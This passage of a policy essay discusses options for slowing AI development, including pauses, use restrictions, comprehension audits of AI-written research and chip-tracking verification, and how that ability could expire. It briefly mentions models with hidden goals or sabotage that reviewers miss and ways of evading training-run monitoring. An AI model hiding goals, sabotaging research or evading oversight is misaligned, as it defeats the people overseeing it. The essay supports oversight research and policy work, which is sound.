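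Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, so other countries would have to take part. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind.

In the AI Futures Project's scenario for 2040, governments successfully delay superintelligence by ten years. Amodei rejects a general pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes developers can make it safe. In the 2040 scenario, international coordination comes before serious domestic regulation, but the project has reconsidered this order, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now think it may be better to start with domestic regulation.

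There is less time to negotiate than the scenario assumes. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if there is no delay. In November 2026, after METR's study of Anthropic, all the forecasters in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) expected AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive during 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress. If they are right, diplomats would have about a year to reach an agreement before AI could do the research alone.

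The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the term capability restraint for holding back AI development when safety requires it. He argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that people should not dismiss extraordinary efforts at restraint. Political will could change dramatically once AI starts to transform the world, and governments with enough political will have made efforts on this scale before. Advanced AI also needs large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain that governments could control.

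Carlsmith is still fairly pessimistic. He thinks domestic regulation is more promising than international agreements, and he leaves open which forms of restraint are both desirable and feasible.

A long delay would postpone the benefits of AI along with its dangers. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about what AI can do, a ten-year delay would mean that many people die of diseases AI could have cured. The delay might still be justified if it reduced the risk enough, which depends on how well researchers use the extra years. A slowdown that also stopped work on oversight tools would lose much of its value.

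### Limits on how people use models

Developers can also keep a model they do not fully trust away from tasks where it could do serious damage. For example, they could let it draft text but not change its own training code, or offer it to only a few customers. This keeps some of the model's benefits, and it is useful when an oversight tool's error rate is acceptable for one use but not another.

Delaying a model's release fails if the danger comes from using the model inside the company. Lotz reports that Anthropic has paused some model launches, but an unreleased model can still work on its successors. Annawang's proposal covers that work because it restricts internal use, unlike rules that begin at public release.

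Developers could also avoid changes that make a model's reasoning harder to read. They would give up some efficiency, since longer chains of thought use more computing power, and might have to reject a better architecture. But readable reasoning is easy to lose, and OpenAI lost some of it in GPT-6 Astra without fully knowing why. Pachocki's limit on pretraining loss might help, because better pretraining seems to increase what a model can work out without writing down its reasoning.

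Outside evaluators can make other promises more credible, though they don't provide more time by themselves. An evaluator working inside a company could check whether staff leave a new model unused for 14 days. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have access similar to an employee's, and he wants the law to require this of all frontier companies. Lifland supports that proposal.

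### Research no faster than people can understand it

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) proposes limiting automated research according to how well people understand it. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research, such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change to a training method, and question the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis. The piece might include hundreds of runs by AI agents. The staff would not be allowed to use AI during the interview.

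Nobody has to understand everything alone, but every key aspect must have someone who does. Bodkin and colleagues set three levels:

- Staff need a thorough understanding of the design, how the code behaves and how the work was carried out.
- They need to know the main findings and their analysis well.
- For a model's internals and the root causes of its behaviour, they need to know only as much as the rest of the industry does.

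If they fail, they must stop developing that piece and any release that depends on it until they can explain the piece. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose permission to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw affected releases and add safeguards.

The proposal responds to a decline in human oversight. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report AI writing at least 75% of their new code. In leading open-source AI projects, they found that the amount of code had grown while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. They also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers who learned a new library with AI help understood it less well and, on average, did not work much faster.

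Comprehension audits would constrain research more tightly as AI does more of it. If understanding the work takes a fifth of the time that research used to take, and AI cannot speed this part up, research could go at most five times as fast as before, however capable the agents became. The trigger also doesn't depend on a mature interpretability tool, because auditors test people, not models.

Auditing a sample of projects is better at detecting a general decline in understanding than a single dangerous gap. If nobody understands 20% of a company's projects, ten random audits have about an 89% chance of including at least one of them. If nobody understands 2%, the chance is about 18%. Auditors could improve those odds by concentrating on the most important work.

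The third level is the main limitation for oversight. Staff could pass by explaining exactly how they trained a model, even if they can't tell whether it has a hidden goal. They might also study an AI-written summary before the interview and repeat its mistakes. The audits could help keep careless reviewers from missing a model's sabotage, but they don't replace the missing tools.

### A slowdown needs its own detection tools

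Evaluators, employees and courts can watch whether a company obeys a domestic waiting period. Rival governments have much less reason to trust each other, so an international slowdown would need ways to find AI chips and detect forbidden training runs. Governments that turned to a slowdown because one set of detection tools was late would then depend on another set.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes what such an agreement would require. States would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power and move all but small groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would also track new chips from the factory, restrict research that made the limit easier to evade, and let other countries verify all of this. People could keep using existing models that are not catastrophically dangerous. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long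 warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction.

Some of these tasks are much closer to being feasible than others.

| Task | Present position, according to Barnett | If the ability is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Track new chips | Few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, so this is relatively easy | Difficult to recover |
| Find existing chips | Most of the computing power is in relatively few large data centres, but smuggled chips and military sites are a problem | Difficult to recover |
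| Check what chips are doing | Monitoring would have to tell training from ordinary use without revealing too much, and resist tampering | Recoverable |
| Enforce research limits | Few people can advance the frontier, but secret state programmes would be hard to rule out | Difficult to recover |

Chip tracking could start before any treaty. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei supports three bills on chips and export controls, including one on chip security. As introduced in 2025, that bill would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips. But a chip's location does not show what the chip is computing, and detecting a hidden training run is harder than locating chips.

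If monitoring isn't trustworthy enough, Barnett suggests that states could give inspectors full access to the work their chips are doing or, as a last resort, switch the chips off. Rivals could verify a shutdown fairly easily, but it would end the economic benefits of the AI models running on those chips. Weak verification tools therefore make a slowdown more expensive and less certain, and the added expense makes it less likely to win political support.

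The 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground tests, which were hard to detect. If AI oversight tools are late, governments might similarly agree to limit very large training runs and leave out smaller ones that they could not detect.

The fallback can work only if governments reach an agreement and can verify it. If the chances of these are 60% and 50% and independent, the fallback has at most a 30% chance of working (0.6 × 0.5), which is the figure to use for the commitment in the decision example. The two chances are probably related, because governments are more willing to sign an agreement they can check, so better verification tools may raise both.

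### How the ability to slow down could expire

Barnett argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use that ability. The agreement he describes works because training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide. Better algorithms steadily reduce that number. Estimates suggest that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year.

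Suppose training a dangerous model would take 100,000 chips today. After about four years at the slow end of that range, or about 14 months at the fast end, a developer could train it in the same time on 1,000 chips. Inspectors would have to find ever smaller groups of chips, just as seismologists had to detect ever smaller explosions. Developers might also learn to spread one training run across many small sites.

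A larger change would come if someone trained a catastrophically dangerous model, which for Barnett includes any model that could automate enough AI research to produce a dangerous successor. Such a model could run on a few chips, so inspectors would have to watch how people used small machines as well as large data centres. Deleting the model would not reassure other countries, because nobody could prove that no copy remained. The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

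Barnett classifies 15 ways of losing the ability to restrain AI by how easily governments could reverse them. Four are reversible, including AI companies' political influence and states' refusal to accept inspections. Six are difficult to reverse, and the other five, including algorithmic progress and the creation of a dangerous model, are almost impossible. Because people may not recognise the point of no return, he recommends acting early with policies that cost relatively little now.

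The timing is the weakest part of the argument, because a twentyfold range in the speed of algorithmic progress makes any expiry date very uncertain. Governments that accept less certainty could also keep a partial slowdown going after perfect verification becomes impossible. Barnett points out that halting AI development, slowing it down or only requiring certain safety methods would all need much the same system for tracking chips and monitoring training, so the argument does not require governments to decide today that development must stop.

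Preparation therefore needs an earlier trigger than the slowdown itself. If a verification system takes two years to build and models will cross a capability threshold at the start of 2029, work has to begin by the start of 2027, before anyone knows whether the oversight tool will be late.
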